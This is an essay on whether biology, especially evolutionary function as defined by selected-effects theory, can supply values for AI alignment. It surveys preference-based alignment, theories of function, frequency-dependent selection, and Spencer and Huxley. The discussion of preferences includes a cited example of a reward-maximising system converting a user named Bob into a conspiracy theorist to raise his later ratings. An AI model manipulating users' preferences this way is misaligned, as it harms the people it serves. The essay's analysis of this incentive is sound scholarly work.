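# Can evolutionary function supply a target for AI values?

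## Why look to biology for an AI's values

AI alignment is the attempt to build artificial intelligence systems that act on the right values. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, divides it into a technical problem, how to encode values in a system so that it reliably does what it ought to do, and a normative problem, which values to choose. The values or goals that a system's makers mean it to act on are its alignment target. Several writers want to take that target from biology, whether from what keeps the human species alive, the health of the biosphere (all life on Earth and the surroundings that support it), or whatever evolution shaped people to do. A biological fact proposed as the basis for an alignment target is a biological anchor.

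A hypothetical case shows what the normative half involves. A government can afford only one of two policies and asks an AI adviser which to choose. The survival policy funds disease surveillance, food reserves and refuges, and raises humanity's chance of surviving the next century from 98 to 99 percent. The welfare policy leaves that chance at 98 percent but spares a billion people most of the illness and poverty they would otherwise suffer. Good training can make the adviser apply a ranking of the two policies faithfully, but the trainers still have to decide which ranking it should apply.

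The technical and moral halves of the problem affect each other. Gabriel doubts the "simple thesis" that engineers can solve the technical half first and load in any values they like afterwards. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can, which suits moral theories on which an agent should maximise something. Rights, which rule out certain acts whatever the total, may be harder to guarantee. A target like "maximise the odds that the species survives" would be convenient for engineers because it suits reinforcement learning, but that isn't evidence that the target is right.

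### The trouble with human preferences

The standard target for an AI's values is human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers ask people to compare a model's outputs, train a second model to predict which outputs people favour, and then train the first model to produce outputs that the second scores highly. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that these people mostly apply standards such as helpfulness and harmlessness, so their answers are evidence about a standard that someone has already chosen. Preferences are much less reliable as a target in their own right than as evidence about such a standard.

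Human preferences are a flawed target for an AI because people want things that harm them, and some want to harm others. Gabriel, drawing on the economist Amartya Sen, adds that people who have had few opportunities learn to want less, so a system that serves their preferences also reinforces their deprivation. Preferences are also hard to infer from behaviour. Many different sets of goals would explain the same behaviour equally well, and behaviour is informative only about choices people actually face, so it can't show how they would choose between policies on extinction.

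Then there is disagreement between people. A theorem of the economist John Harsanyi looks as if it might help. Suppose that every person, and the AI as well, obeys the axioms of expected utility theory (the standard mathematical account of rational choice under risk), that all of them share the same beliefs about the facts, and that the AI prefers x to y whenever everyone does. Then the AI's utility function has to be a weighted sum of the individual ones:

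U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

The theorem gives the form of the sum but doesn't set the weights. Harsanyi argued for equal weights, reasoning that someone who didn't know which person they would be should count everyone equally. But equal weights mean little without a common scale for comparing one person's gains with another's losses, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that any such scale needs a moral justification that utility theory cannot provide. The adviser's dilemma adds another problem, because the people with the most to lose from extinction are mostly unborn and have no preferences to add up.

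Preferences also change, and an AI system can change them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine a system that can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. Bob starts out hating the idea and rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates every later one at +100. If the system maximizes the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each moment, which is roughly what recommender systems trained on clicks do, the best policy over any run longer than two steps is to convert him. Scoring everything by Bob's initial preferences removes that incentive, but if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep showing him conspiracy theories indefinitely. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of defining alignment for people whose preferences shift, and find that all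 eight either reward influence people would object to or are so cautious that in many settings the system should do nothing.

Asking people what they prefer can also change their answers. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) draws on decades of psychology to argue that people partly construct their preferences as they answer. In a classic experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people liked a medical treatment better when told its survival rate than when told the equivalent death rate. Similarly, the survival policy could be described as raising the chance of survival from 98 to 99 percent, which sounds minor, or as halving the risk of extinction, which sounds like a major achievement.

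One repair is to align AI with what people would want if they were better informed and more rational. Gabriel is unconvinced, and cites Hume's view that full information and good reasoning about means are compatible with any end, including a cruel one. The best-known proposal of this kind is Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", which looks to what humanity would want if it knew more, thought faster and were closer to what it wishes to be. The essay *Alignment to What?* objects that this is circular. Someone has to decide which changes count as improvements. If they decide by preference, they are using preferences to justify preferences, and if they decide by some other standard, that standard is the real foundation.

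None of this requires turning to biology. Gabriel's own answer is to look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could each endorse, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have the affected parties negotiate standards for each role an AI system plays. Both approaches depend on human agreement, though, and some writers want a foundation that does not.

### What biology seems to offer

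*Alignment to What?* argues that a heart that fails to circulate blood is defective whatever anyone thinks, and that what makes a human being healthy is likewise something to discover through biology, psychology and medicine. The essay's framework is the natural law tradition of Thomas Aquinas, which is centuries older than Darwin, but writers who start from evolution find biology appealing for similar reasons. Researchers can check biological claims, and all humans share an evolutionary past, whatever their religion or politics. No company designed that past, which matters to anyone who fears, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do, that an AI built to serve everybody's summed preferences would in practice bring "a tyranny of creator values".

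The proposals differ in the target they choose. Hou and Green (2023), in *Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment*, look for values tied to "our nature as a species" and begin with survival. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* seeks a definition of "human values" in an established science that would also explain when people are likely to be wrong about their own values. Other researchers think a human-centred target is a mistake. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) warns that fitting AI to observed human behaviour builds in a bias towards humans, and two papers from October 2026 extend the target to the rest of life. *Beyond the greenwash* (2026) examines a preference for outcomes that benefit human welfare, the biosphere and the AI system's own continued capability together. *Teach reality, not ethics* (2026) describes a set of training texts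 about how human welfare and the biosphere sustain each other, through pollination, soil and fisheries, for example, and how the AI system depends on both. The texts support each dependency with documented cases, and their rules exclude anything the AI does for humans or the biosphere.

The title of that last paper suggests that facts can substitute for values. This may well be sound as a technique, since both October papers cite evidence that ordinary safety training is shallow and that later training can accidentally remove it. But it addresses only the technical half of the problem. On the normative half, somebody still decided to aim for care for humans, the biosphere and AI, and chose the facts accordingly. Training on equally true facts about how predators and parasites flourish would presumably produce a different disposition.

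### Natural selection and fitness

Natural selection is the process by which heritable traits become more common because their bearers reproduce more. Rubin explains in *Inclusive Fitness and Kin Selection* that a trait spreads when the organisms that have it leave more offspring than the average organism in the population. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* (2003) defines an organism's fitness as its expected number of offspring.

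Some traits seem impossible if fitness counts only an organism's own offspring. A worker honey bee spends her life gathering food for her mother's larvae and has no young of her own. In 1964 the biologist Bill Hamilton dealt with such cases by introducing inclusive fitness. It counts the offspring that an organism causes to exist, whether its own or a relative's, and weights each relative's offspring by r, the relative's relatedness to the organism.

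Suppose a bird raises one fewer chick because she spends time feeding her sister's chicks, and three more of her sister's chicks survive as a result. The cost c is 1, the benefit b is 3, and their relatedness r is ½ if they are full sisters. Helping changes her inclusive fitness by rb − c = ½ × 3 − 1 = +½, so selection favours it. If she helped a first cousin instead, r would be ⅛ and the change would be ⅜ − 1 = −⅝, so selection would work against it. Hamilton's rule states that selection favours helping when rb is greater than c. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane joked that he would lay down his life for two brothers or eight cousins, the numbers at which rb equals c.

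Relatedness, r, measures how much more likely a relative is than others to share a trait, rather than the total probability that it does. If 40 percent of the birds are helpers, then in a simple model a helper's sister is a helper with probability 0.7 and a non-helper's sister with probability 0.2, so r is the difference, 0.5. A bird that helped neighbours at random would benefit non-helpers as much as helpers, so it would give up some of its own reproduction without making the trait more common.

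Biologists call the bird's behaviour altruism, and Rubin stresses that the word implies neither morality nor intention. It also doesn't imply that the behaviour benefits the species. Hamilton's rule compares bearers of a trait with non-bearers and doesn't include the size of the whole population. Rubin notes that killing another animal's young often benefits the killer, so selection can favour such killing even when it reduces the species' numbers.

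### Four meanings of "evolution's purpose"

When people talk about what evolution is "for", they conflate at least four things. One is the effect for which selection favoured a trait. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but the pumping is what helped ancestral animals reproduce. Under selected-effects theory, a leading account of biological function, a trait's function is an effect of this kind.

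What organisms want is separate from their evolutionary function. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, observes that humans reproduce because they find eating, sex and caring for children rewarding, but he denies that this makes reproduction their true final goal. He calls it only "the goal nature imperfectly designed us to achieve". People pursue the rewards, and often find ways to get them without reproducing.

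A purpose might also be whatever keeps a species in existence, such as enough births, enough food and the absence of a catastrophic asteroid impact. Or it might be whatever sustains the biosphere, which existed without humans for most of its history.

Whether contraception goes against "evolution's purpose" depends on which of the four meanings is used. Contraception prevents reproduction, the effect for which selection favoured sexual desire, but it gives the people who use it what they want. In a world of more than eight billion people, it hardly affects the survival of the species, and it may ease the pressure on other forms of life. Switching between meanings can also spoil an argument about AI, such as "Humans evolved to survive, so AI should protect humanity." The premise is about traits that helped individual ancestors reproduce, while the conclusion is about the continued existence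 of a species, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

### Four questions for any biological anchor

The answer to the adviser's dilemma depends on whose survival or function counts, and the candidates include genes, organisms, groups, species and the biosphere. The survival policy looks best if the species counts, while the welfare policy has a strong claim if living people count individually. If the biosphere counts, the adviser would first want to know what each policy does to forests and oceans. Gabriel raises the same issue for human interests, asking whether the unborn and other animals should be considered, and the issue remains if we look to biology instead.

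It can be unclear which effect of a behaviour is the relevant one. Petersen uses an old philosophical example, a frog that snaps at a small dark thing moving across its view. An observer could describe the frog's target as a dark speck, a fly, food, or something that raises inclusive fitness. Usually all four descriptions fit the same object, but a metal pellet flicked past the frog fits only the first. A sufficiently capable AI system could create many situations in which descriptions that used to coincide no longer do. For example, an AI adviser told to secure "human survival" might protect a civilisation, or a few thousand people in a bunker.

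Gabriel argues that facts about what people do or believe cannot by themselves show what anyone ought to do, and the same is true of facts about evolution. Deriving an "ought" from them requires a bridge premise, an evaluative statement such as "it is good that humanity continues". Many people would accept that premise, but the moral justification then comes from it rather than from evolution, and someone had to choose it.

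A target for AI values is determinate if it gives one answer, or a narrow range of answers, when options conflict. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* concedes that evolved moral intuitions give only an approximate, partial ordering of outcomes. They rule out killing everyone, but on many other questions people's intuitions are unclear and they disagree. A preference for outcomes in which humans, biosphere and AI all gain doesn't help when one of them has to lose. Hou and Green's rule that "survival must precede flourishing" selects the survival policy on a strict reading. But if that policy raised the odds of survival by one in a billion instead of one in a hundred, while the welfare policy still spared a billion people, the ranking might change. A determinate target has to specify how small the gain in survival odds must be before the welfare policy ranks higher, or else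 imply that it never does.

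## The heart: how selected-effects theory assigns functions

When biologists say that pumping is the heart's function and that the noise it makes is a side effect, they are also applying a standard. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998), things ought, in some sense, to perform their functions, and failing to do so is a kind of error. By this standard, a heart that stops pumping has gone wrong, while one that pumped silently would only be unusual. People also cite pumping to explain why animals have hearts. This is puzzling because pumping is an effect of having a heart, and an effect comes after its cause and so can't bring it about.

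Selected-effects theory deals with all of this through the idea that a heart's function depends on what earlier hearts did. If any theory can derive a purpose from human evolution without first assuming one, this looks like the best candidate.

### From Wright's two clauses to natural selection

The idea goes back to an analysis that the philosopher Larry Wright published in 1973. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) sets it out, an effect is a thing's function when two conditions hold:

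(a) the thing is there because it has that effect, and

(b) the effect results from the presence of the thing.

Pumping passes both tests, but the heart's noise passes only (b), since thumping isn't why people have hearts. Similarly, noses hold up glasses, but that isn't why people have noses. If the "because" in (a) refers to the pumping of earlier hearts, the explanation doesn't require an effect to precede its cause.

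Wright meant his analysis to cover artefacts as well as organs, but it was so broad that it counted some effects as functions when they weren't. The philosopher Christopher Boorse imagined a scientist who notices chlorine gas escaping through a break in a hose and passes out from the fumes before he can mend it. The break is still there because it releases gas, and the gas escapes because the break is there, so both clauses of Wright's analysis hold even though releasing gas isn't the break's function.

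Much of the later literature refined Wright's idea, even where its writers denied it, as Godfrey-Smith observed in *Functions* (1993). The two most influential versions exclude the hose by requiring a particular kind of history. Ruth Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) gives an item the "proper function" F, roughly, when it is a copy of earlier items that did F, partly because of features it has inherited from them, and when it exists because they did F. The break in the hose isn't a copy of anything, so it has no proper function. Karen Neander's *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991) defines a part's function as whatever earlier parts of its type did that added to their owners' inclusive fitness and so caused natural selection to favour the genes behind the part.

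In rough outline, ancestral animals varied in how well their hearts pumped blood. Those with better hearts left more offspring, who inherited the relevant genes, and eventually all their descendants had such hearts. The noise hearts make also spread, but only because it came with the pumping. An animal with a strong, silent heart would have left just as many offspring, while one with a loud heart that pumped badly would have left fewer.

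The same history makes malfunction possible. *Functions and Populations* (Garson, 2024) explains that whether a trait has a function depends on its past, while its ability to perform that function depends on its present condition. A heart in cardiac arrest descends from hearts that spread because they pumped blood, so pumping is still its function even though it is failing to pump. A trait can also have a function that it usually fails to perform. *Teleological functional explanations* (Capraru) repeats Millikan's example of sperm, whose function is to fertilise eggs although most never do.

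An old objection is that William Harvey described the heart's pumping in 1616, more than two centuries before Darwin published, so he can't have been talking about natural selection. Millikan replies that she is defining what functions are, not what people have in mind when they use the word, much as chemists found out that water is H₂O long after people began talking about it. Neander replies that she is analysing the concept that present-day biologists use, which may differ from Harvey's.

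### Other theories of function

In 1975 Robert Cummins argued that philosophers had been trying to explain the wrong thing. He thought they should explain how a complicated system does what it does, and that a part's function is its contribution to that. The heart contributes pumping to the body's capacity to deliver oxygen, and the valves contribute to the heart's capacity to pump, just as pistons contribute to a car's capacity to carry people. A part's history has no bearing on its function in this sense, so many effects qualify as causal-role functions. *Rethinking Biological Functions* counts the pressure waves from a beating heart as one, though selection never favoured hearts for making them. A cancer researcher can likewise ask what a blood vessel contributes to a tumour's growth. But the account has trouble with malfunction. If a hole in the heart's inner wall stops it circulating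 enough blood, Cummins's account implies that the heart lacks the function of circulating it, rather than that it has the function and fails to perform it. Cummins accepts that result.

On organisational accounts, a part has a function if it helps to maintain the organism and the organism in turn maintains the part. The heart qualifies because the blood it circulates also supplies the heart. Reproduction is harder to fit in, since a sperm cell does nothing to maintain the body that made it. Capraru adds the case of *Toxoplasma gondii*, a parasite that changes the behaviour of the mice it infects. If it does so because the change spreads the parasite, then spreading the parasite seems to be the change's function, as it is on selected-effects theory. But the change doesn't help the mouse, or the mouse and parasite together, to survive, so it has no function on an organisational account. Defenders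 can respond by extending the "system" across generations, but the philosophers Marc Artiga and Manolo Martínez argue that this turns the account into a version of Wright's.

On forward-looking accounts, such as Bigelow and Pargetter's in *Functions* (1987), a trait's function is what it tends to contribute to survival and reproduction from now on. These accounts differ most from selected-effects theory on traits that are new or out of date. Suppose a mutation gives one animal a better immune protein. On a forward-looking account, the protein has a function immediately. On selected-effects theory, it has none until selection has acted on it, which García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2023), in *Biological functions are causes, not effects*, count as a standard objection. The human craving for sugar, by contrast, has a selected effect because it led people's ancestors to scarce sources of energy,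 but where sweets are cheap it may well do more harm than good. An AI system instructed to help human traits fulfil their functions might therefore indulge the craving on selected-effects theory and ignore it on a forward-looking account.

Forward-looking accounts may also depend on history more than they appear to. Whether a trait helps an animal depends on where the animal lives, so Bigelow and Pargetter specify its natural habitat. Garson argues in *There Are No Ahistorical Theories of Function* that this still relies on the past, because what counts as a species' natural habitat depends on its history.

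Many philosophers conclude that biologists need more than one concept of function. Within biology, a palaeontologist and a physiologist can each use the concept that suits their work. Having several concepts is more of a problem for anyone who wants to derive an AI's values from biology, because the values can depend on which concept is used, and biology doesn't determine which one to use.

### Which effect is the function?

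The heart pumps blood, which supplies the tissues with oxygen, keeps the animal alive and helps it reproduce. Each of these effects contributed to the spread of hearts, so selected-effects theory alone doesn't settle which one is the heart's function. García-Valdecasas and Deacon say that selected-effects theorists take the function to be distributing oxygen and nutrients, whereas Harvey and most others have said it is pumping. The difference usually doesn't matter, but either effect can occur without the other. During open-heart surgery, a machine supplies the tissues while the heart is still. In a patient whose lungs are failing, the heart may pump normally while the tissues go short of oxygen.

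In a 1995 paper, Neander proposed a rule for such cases. In her example, an antelope's altered haemoglobin takes up more oxygen, which lets the antelope live at higher altitudes and so leave more young. All of these effects are functions of the alteration, but she judges whether a part is working by its nearest effect, the job the part itself does. This fits medical practice, since a doctor wouldn't diagnose heart disease in the patient with bad lungs merely because the tissues lacked oxygen. And if each organ's job were reproduction, every organ in a sterile animal would be malfunctioning.

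The rule has a more controversial result for the frog that snaps at flies and metal pellets alike. Ramana, Steve and John set out a common view in *Dialogue on What It Means For something to Have A Function/Purpose*, that the snap is supposed to catch flies and sometimes catches other debris by mistake. Neander thinks the frog's visual system has the job of detecting small, dark, moving things, so a frog that snaps at a pellet has seen correctly and been unlucky. Millikan disagrees because she looks at what the rest of the frog needs when it acts on the signal. The stomach needs food, and signals that led only to pellets would never have kept a frog alive.

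Jerry Fodor, a critic of the whole approach, thought that natural selection couldn't settle the matter. If nearly all the specks in ancestral ponds were flies, then frogs that went for specks and frogs that went for flies would have had equally many offspring. That conclusion is too quick, because we can ask what would have happened if specks and flies hadn't coincided. Specks without nutrients would have done the frogs no good, and motionless flies wouldn't have set off the snap. Both facts belong to the causal history, so the history supports both Neander's description of the eye and Millikan's description of the meal. Which description gives "the" function depends on which part of the frog we are asking about.

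Anyone setting an alignment target, however, has to choose where in the chain to stop. At the near end are thousands of small functions, such as pumping blood, which give an AI adviser almost no guidance on choosing between policies. At the far end every trait has the same function, contributing to reproduction, and the adviser would advocate large families. The goals that people find attractive, such as health and long life, lie somewhere in the middle. There may be excellent reasons to stop there, but they can't be based on what selection favoured, because it favoured every link in the chain.

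### Functions that change

Feathers may first have spread because they helped in courtship displays. Later they kept animals warm, and later still they helped control flight. If a trait's function were whatever first made it spread, a swift's wing feathers would be for display, which is absurd.

Godfrey-Smith's "modern history" theory of 1994 avoids this by defining a trait's function as the effect that explains why selection has recently maintained it. On this theory, swifts' feathers are for flight, but ostriches' wings no longer are. Paul Griffiths suggested defining the recent past as a period long enough for a useless trait to have begun to degenerate. Critics still find this vague, and the period would vary between traits, depending on how quickly each would degenerate.

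Capraru finds a deeper difficulty. The theory was originally attractive because it used a thing's function to explain why the thing exists. Ostriches have wings partly because their remote ancestors flew with them, but everyone agrees that flight is no longer the wings' function. A cut-off date gives the right answer about ostriches, but that date doesn't follow from the idea that functions explain why things exist.

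For humans, the choice of date makes a large difference. If it is a hundred thousand years ago, the relevant conditions are those of small foraging groups, whereas a date within the last few thousand years brings in farming, cities and epidemics. The later date also brings in traits such as the ability to digest milk in adulthood, which spread with dairy herding. Under the modern-history theory, functions can also change in the future. If people with a particular temperament have more children over the next few hundred generations, whatever that temperament does to cause this will become its function. A target that tracked functions would then drift towards whatever traits the people with the most children happened to have.

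### Hawks, doves and finches

In the examples so far, selection favoured one variant, such as the better heart or the warmer feather. Often no single variant is always best, because how well a trait does depends on how common it is. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, and the standard illustration is John Maynard Smith's Hawk–Dove game.

Two birds meet over a resource worth V. Hawks fight for it and doves don't. A hawk that meets a dove takes everything. Two doves share, getting V/2 each. Two hawks fight, one wins V, and the other pays a cost C for its injuries, so on average each gets (V − C)/2. Let V be 2 and C be 4, in units of fitness added to or taken from what a bird would otherwise have. The average payoffs are then:

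| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk gets | −1 | 2 |
| Dove gets | 0 | 1 |

If a fraction p of the birds are hawks and they meet at random, the average payoffs are:

Hawk: p × (−1) + (1 − p) × 2 = 2 − 3p

Dove: p × 0 + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 − p

When one bird in ten is a hawk, hawks average 1.7 and doves 0.9, so hawks spread. When nine in ten are hawks, hawks average −0.7 and doves 0.1, so hawks decline. If p is the fraction of hawks, the payoffs are equal when 2 − 3p = 1 − p, which gives p = ½. In general, if V is less than C, the fraction of hawks settles at V/C.

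Something similar happens among Gouldian finches in northern Australia. Red-headed birds have high testosterone and drive black-headed birds out of nesting holes, but when red-heads are common they fight each other so much that they neglect their young. The population stays at about one red-head to three black-heads. Christie, Brusse and colleagues, in *Are biological traits explained by their ‘selected effect’ functions?* (2022), use these birds to argue against the claim that a selected effect explains why a trait exists. According to selected-effects theory, the function of the red-heads' high testosterone is to defeat rivals for nest holes. But that doesn't explain why a quarter of the birds have it, or why red-heads haven't taken over. It doesn't even fully explain why there are any red-heads, because in some models a population of red-heads alone would collapse. The real explanation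 is the balance between the two types, which the stated function leaves out.

Christie and colleagues make a similar point about zebras. Suppose that stripes deter biting flies only because most of the flies' other hosts are plain, and the flies have evolved to target those. If striped animals became the majority, the flies would adapt and stripes would attract bites. The function of stripes would still be "deterring flies", although they helped zebras only because they were rare. Christie and colleagues argue that the statement of function would be the same whether or not stripes evolved this way, and they don't claim that stripes did.

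Matthewson and Lean (2022), in *Function, explanation, and other biological concerns*, introduced eight commentaries on the paper. Okasha (2022), in *Function in the Light of Frequency-Dependent Selection*, replies that a function was never a full explanation. To explain why fish have gills, a biologist also has to mention the genes, the alternatives and the environment, and the same is true of the finches. At the balance point, each bird is doing as well as it could, given what the others are doing, and winning nest holes is an indispensable part of why the red-heads persist. For Okasha, someone who knew the whole evolutionary history must be able to work out the function, but the reverse isn't required.

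According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Garson replies that Christie and colleagues mistake what statements of function are meant to explain. In the two-thousand-year-old philosophical debate about purposes in nature, naming a recent or partial contribution to fitness is often enough. In his 2024 paper, Garson says that a function helps explain why a trait has any frequency above zero. Among ruffs, a kind of wading bird, about one male in a hundred looks like a female, and the features of these males still have functions.

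These replies save the theory by making its claim more modest. If a selected effect is only one of several things needed to explain a trait, Dewey asks in *Pressing Christie, Brusse, et al.’s Objection*, why call that one the function? Okasha has a good answer for biologists, who want to know what a trait does for its bearer. But philosophers also use functions to decide which minds are disordered and which beliefs are mistaken, and those uses require a stronger justification for the choice. Christie and colleagues complain that, until someone works through the evolutionary details, the theory merely gives people's intuitions about how things ought to be "an air of respectability" borrowed from the prestige of natural selection.

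Okasha himself thinks the theory fails where selection never reaches an equilibrium. Male side-blotched lizards in California come in three types. Orange-throated males hold large territories, blue-throated males hold smaller ones, and yellow-throated males look like females and sneak matings on other males' land. Orange beats blue, blue beats yellow and yellow beats orange, so each type becomes common in turn, as in a game of rock, paper, scissors. At any moment most males are using a losing strategy. Selected-effects theory assigns a function to each strategy, since each has been advantageous at some time, but Okasha doubts that the strategies have functions at all. Requiring a trait to be useful now wouldn't help, because functions would then appear and disappear as the cycle turned.

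The finches also pose a problem for anyone who wants to derive a goal from biology. Suppose a conservation agency wanted to help Gouldian finches do what they evolved to do. Red-heads' aggression has the function of winning nest holes, and black-heads' restraint has the function of saving effort for their young. Helping one hinders the other, and the functions don't determine how many of each there should be. Selection stops at a balance of one to three, but that isn't necessarily the best outcome for the finches. In the numerical example, birds average ½ each at the balance point but would average 1 in a population of only doves, so selection moves the population away from the state in which its members do best.

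### What "supposed to" amounts to

Langurs are monkeys of South Asia that often live in troops with a single breeding male. When a new male takes over, he may kill the infants that are still nursing. The primatologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy argued in the 1970s that this is an adaptation. A nursing mother is usually infertile, but if she loses her infant she can soon conceive again with the new male. If Hrdy is right, killing infants helped past males leave more offspring, and it has a selected-effects function in the same sense as the beating of a heart. A male who took over a troop and left the infants alone might then be malfunctioning.

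The langur is therefore supposed to kill only in a thin sense. Garson uses "normative" to mean only that a trait with a function can fail to perform it. Capraru writes that norms of this kind "are not prescriptive", and cites Millikan's remark that even a numerical average is a norm, since things can depart from it. A household with three children departs from an average of two without doing anything wrong. Similarly, a langur that fails to kill departs from what made his ancestors successful, but that gives neither him nor anyone watching a reason to wish he had killed.

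Hearts were selected for pumping, and nearly everyone wants their heart to pump, so it is easy to miss when "supposed to" shifts from meaning the selected effect to meaning the desirable one. Less pleasant human traits show the difference as clearly as langurs do. Garson suggests that male jealousy may have the function of making men wary of their partners' infidelity. He also mentions a conjecture that psychopathy, or some part of it such as lack of empathy, is advantageous when very few people have it. If the conjecture is true, a psychopath's lack of empathy is working as it should, but nobody would conclude that an AI system ought to protect it.

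A defender of biological anchors might instead try an organisational account, on which the langur's infanticide has no function because it does nothing to maintain his own body. But caring for his offspring wouldn't maintain his body either, so the account would have to exclude parental care as well, or else cover reproduction and assign functions to both. A defender who chose a theory of function because it excluded the cruelty would also be using a moral judgement to choose the theory.

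### Life without ancestors

All this assumes that functions don't depend on values, so a biologist can discover them without judging anything to be good or bad. Some philosophers reject that assumption, in some cases by imagining situations in which selection occurs without giving anything a function. Mark Bedau described a lifeless world in which crystals undergo natural selection, and held that nothing in it has a function. A selected-effects theorist can answer him by adding the condition that only parts of living things have functions.

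Nguyen, in *A Functional Naturalism*, argues in the other direction, with a case of function without selection. Synthetic biologists are trying to build a living cell from lifeless molecules. The cell needs a container, a metabolism and a program, meaning stored information that controls its growth and reproduction. In 2016 a team under Steen Rasmussen reported that it had most of these working but could not yet copy DNA effectively. Nguyen imagines the first cell made this way and calls it Eve. Some part of Eve takes in resources and uses them for growth and repair, and without it Eve would die. Surely that part has the function of metabolism. But Eve has no parents, and selection has never acted on any of its traits.

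Nguyen adds a second character, Alice, to answer the objection that the part gets its function from the people who designed it, as a watch does. Alice is an expert who bangs her head and then believes that the part for metabolism stores information and the part for information runs the metabolism. She still remembers how to put the molecules together, and she builds an exact duplicate of Eve called Steve. Nobody intended the part that runs Steve's metabolism to do so, yet it keeps Steve alive just as Eve's keeps Eve alive. Nguyen concludes that both parts have a biological function that does not depend on selection or on anyone's intentions.

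Selected-effects theorists can deny this, as some already do for Swampman, a long-standing example of a perfect copy of a man that a freak accident assembles in a swamp. Capraru accepts that nothing in Swampman's body has a function. Ramana and colleagues resist that conclusion in their dialogue, where Ramana suggests that evolution explains how such an unlikely arrangement as a heart came to exist, and that what makes it a pump is a separate question about the arrangement itself. Much of the disagreement goes away if there is more than one concept of function. Eve's metabolic part plainly has a causal role. It has no history of selection to explain why it is there, but its presence is fully explained by the people who assembled it.

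Even if Nguyen is right about Eve, the example counts only against theories that require selection. Causal-role and organisational accounts don't mention values either, and they do give Eve's part a function. To show that function involves value, Nguyen needs the further argument that explanations by function are themselves evaluative, because a biological function has good effects for the organism that has it. That may be so, but those effects are good only for that organism. Killing infants is good for a male langur, in the sense that it helps him leave descendants, but very bad for the infants. A theory of function that included this sort of value would give an AI adviser a separate good for each organism and no way to rank them.

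### From traits to whole organisms

Whichever way these disputes go, selected-effects theory assigns functions to traits. Neander's definition is explicitly about a part of an organism, because the theory explains a part's function by how it helped whole organisms reproduce. Hearts have the function of pumping because animals with better pumps outreproduced animals with worse ones. For a whole animal to get a function in the same way, it would have to be part of something larger that did better than its rivals because of what the animal did. A worker honey bee may qualify, since colonies with good workers leave more daughter colonies. A human being is not part of anything that reproduces as clearly as a bee colony does.

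A species is further still from meeting the condition. Garson and the philosopher Frédéric Bouchard have widened the theory to cover things that last without reproducing, perhaps including parts of ecosystems, but on Millikan's and Neander's versions a function requires ancestors that did the same job. An AI adviser might have a complete list of the selected effects of human organs and instincts, including the craving for sugar. To derive the survival policy from that list, it would also need the premise that humanity itself has a function. The history of selection can't support that premise as it does for hearts, because there were no earlier humanities whose effects explain why humanity exists now.

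## Spencer's evolutionary ethics and Moore's objection

Even if humanity has no function, evolution could still supply a goal, provided that the direction of life's evolution is also a direction of improvement. The Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer made the best-known attempt to show that it is in *The Data of Ethics* (1879). He thought moral rules were losing their religious authority, and he wanted to give them a scientific basis before people abandoned them.

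### From "more evolved" to "good"

Spencer defines conduct as acts adjusted to ends, in animals as well as people, and considers it more evolved when the acts serve their ends better. Some microscopic creatures swim at random, and their survival depends on chance. A cod looks for food, but so ineffectively that it takes a million eggs to produce two adults. An elephant finds food at a distance, fights off attackers, cools itself in rivers and warns its herd of danger. Longer life is only part of the improvement. An oyster may outlive a cuttlefish but does far less in the same time, so Spencer measures life by its length multiplied by its "breadth", the amount of activity in a given time.

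Animals also have to raise their young and live among others. A hawk feeds its chicks by killing small birds, and Spencer regards conduct as incompletely evolved as long as one creature's success requires another's failure. Conduct is fully evolved, in his view, when everyone can live a full life and raise a family without stopping others from doing the same, and preferably while helping them. Only a permanently peaceful society would allow that. Spencer concludes that conduct "gains ethical sanction" as it becomes less warlike and more cooperative, a view very different from the ruthless competition that people often associate with evolutionary ethics.

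Spencer next takes "good" to mean well adapted to an end, since we call a knife good if it cuts well and an umbrella bad if it lets in the rain. On this definition, good conduct is whatever best serves the ends of self-preservation, raising children and helping others to live, which is the same conduct he has just described as more evolved.

This step is weaker than it looks. A burglar's leap between two roofs can be a very good jump without being morally good. Being well adapted to an end makes conduct morally good only if the end is worth pursuing. Spencer acknowledges that his argument rests on "an assumption of extreme significance", namely that life is worth living. Someone who thinks life is a misfortune ought to condemn whatever prolongs it. But Spencer holds that optimists and pessimists both judge life by whether it brings more pleasure than pain. If cuts and bruises felt pleasant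 and left people fitter for work, he argues, nobody would object to assault, so the pain an act causes must be what makes it bad.

Spencer's case therefore needs hedonism (the view that pleasure is the only thing good in itself) as well as the factual claim that life is pleasant on balance. It also needs a scale on which some conduct is more evolved than other conduct, and natural selection doesn't provide one. Cod have survived by laying vast numbers of eggs and elephants by caring for a few calves, and neither method yields greater fitness. Spencer ranks human "races" on his scale using evidence such as the quality of their clothes and houses. He built a preference for rich, busy, secure lives into the scale before drawing any moral conclusion from it.

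### Huxley's reply

In his Romanes Lecture of 1893, the biologist T. H. Huxley, a famous defender of Darwin, attacked what was called the "ethics of evolution". He had little doubt that moral feelings had evolved, but he argued that immoral feelings had evolved too, so a murderer follows nature just as much as a philanthropist does. He concluded that learning how both kinds of feeling arose gives us no new reason to prefer one to the other.

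Huxley blamed some of the confusion on the phrase "survival of the fittest", because "fittest" sounds like "best". But fitness depends on the conditions. If the northern hemisphere cooled enough, he said, the fittest plants might be lichens and microscopic algae, and nobody would call that progress. He thought moral progress in society depends on combating natural selection rather than imitating it, and on checking it "at every step" so that as many people as possible become fit to survive.

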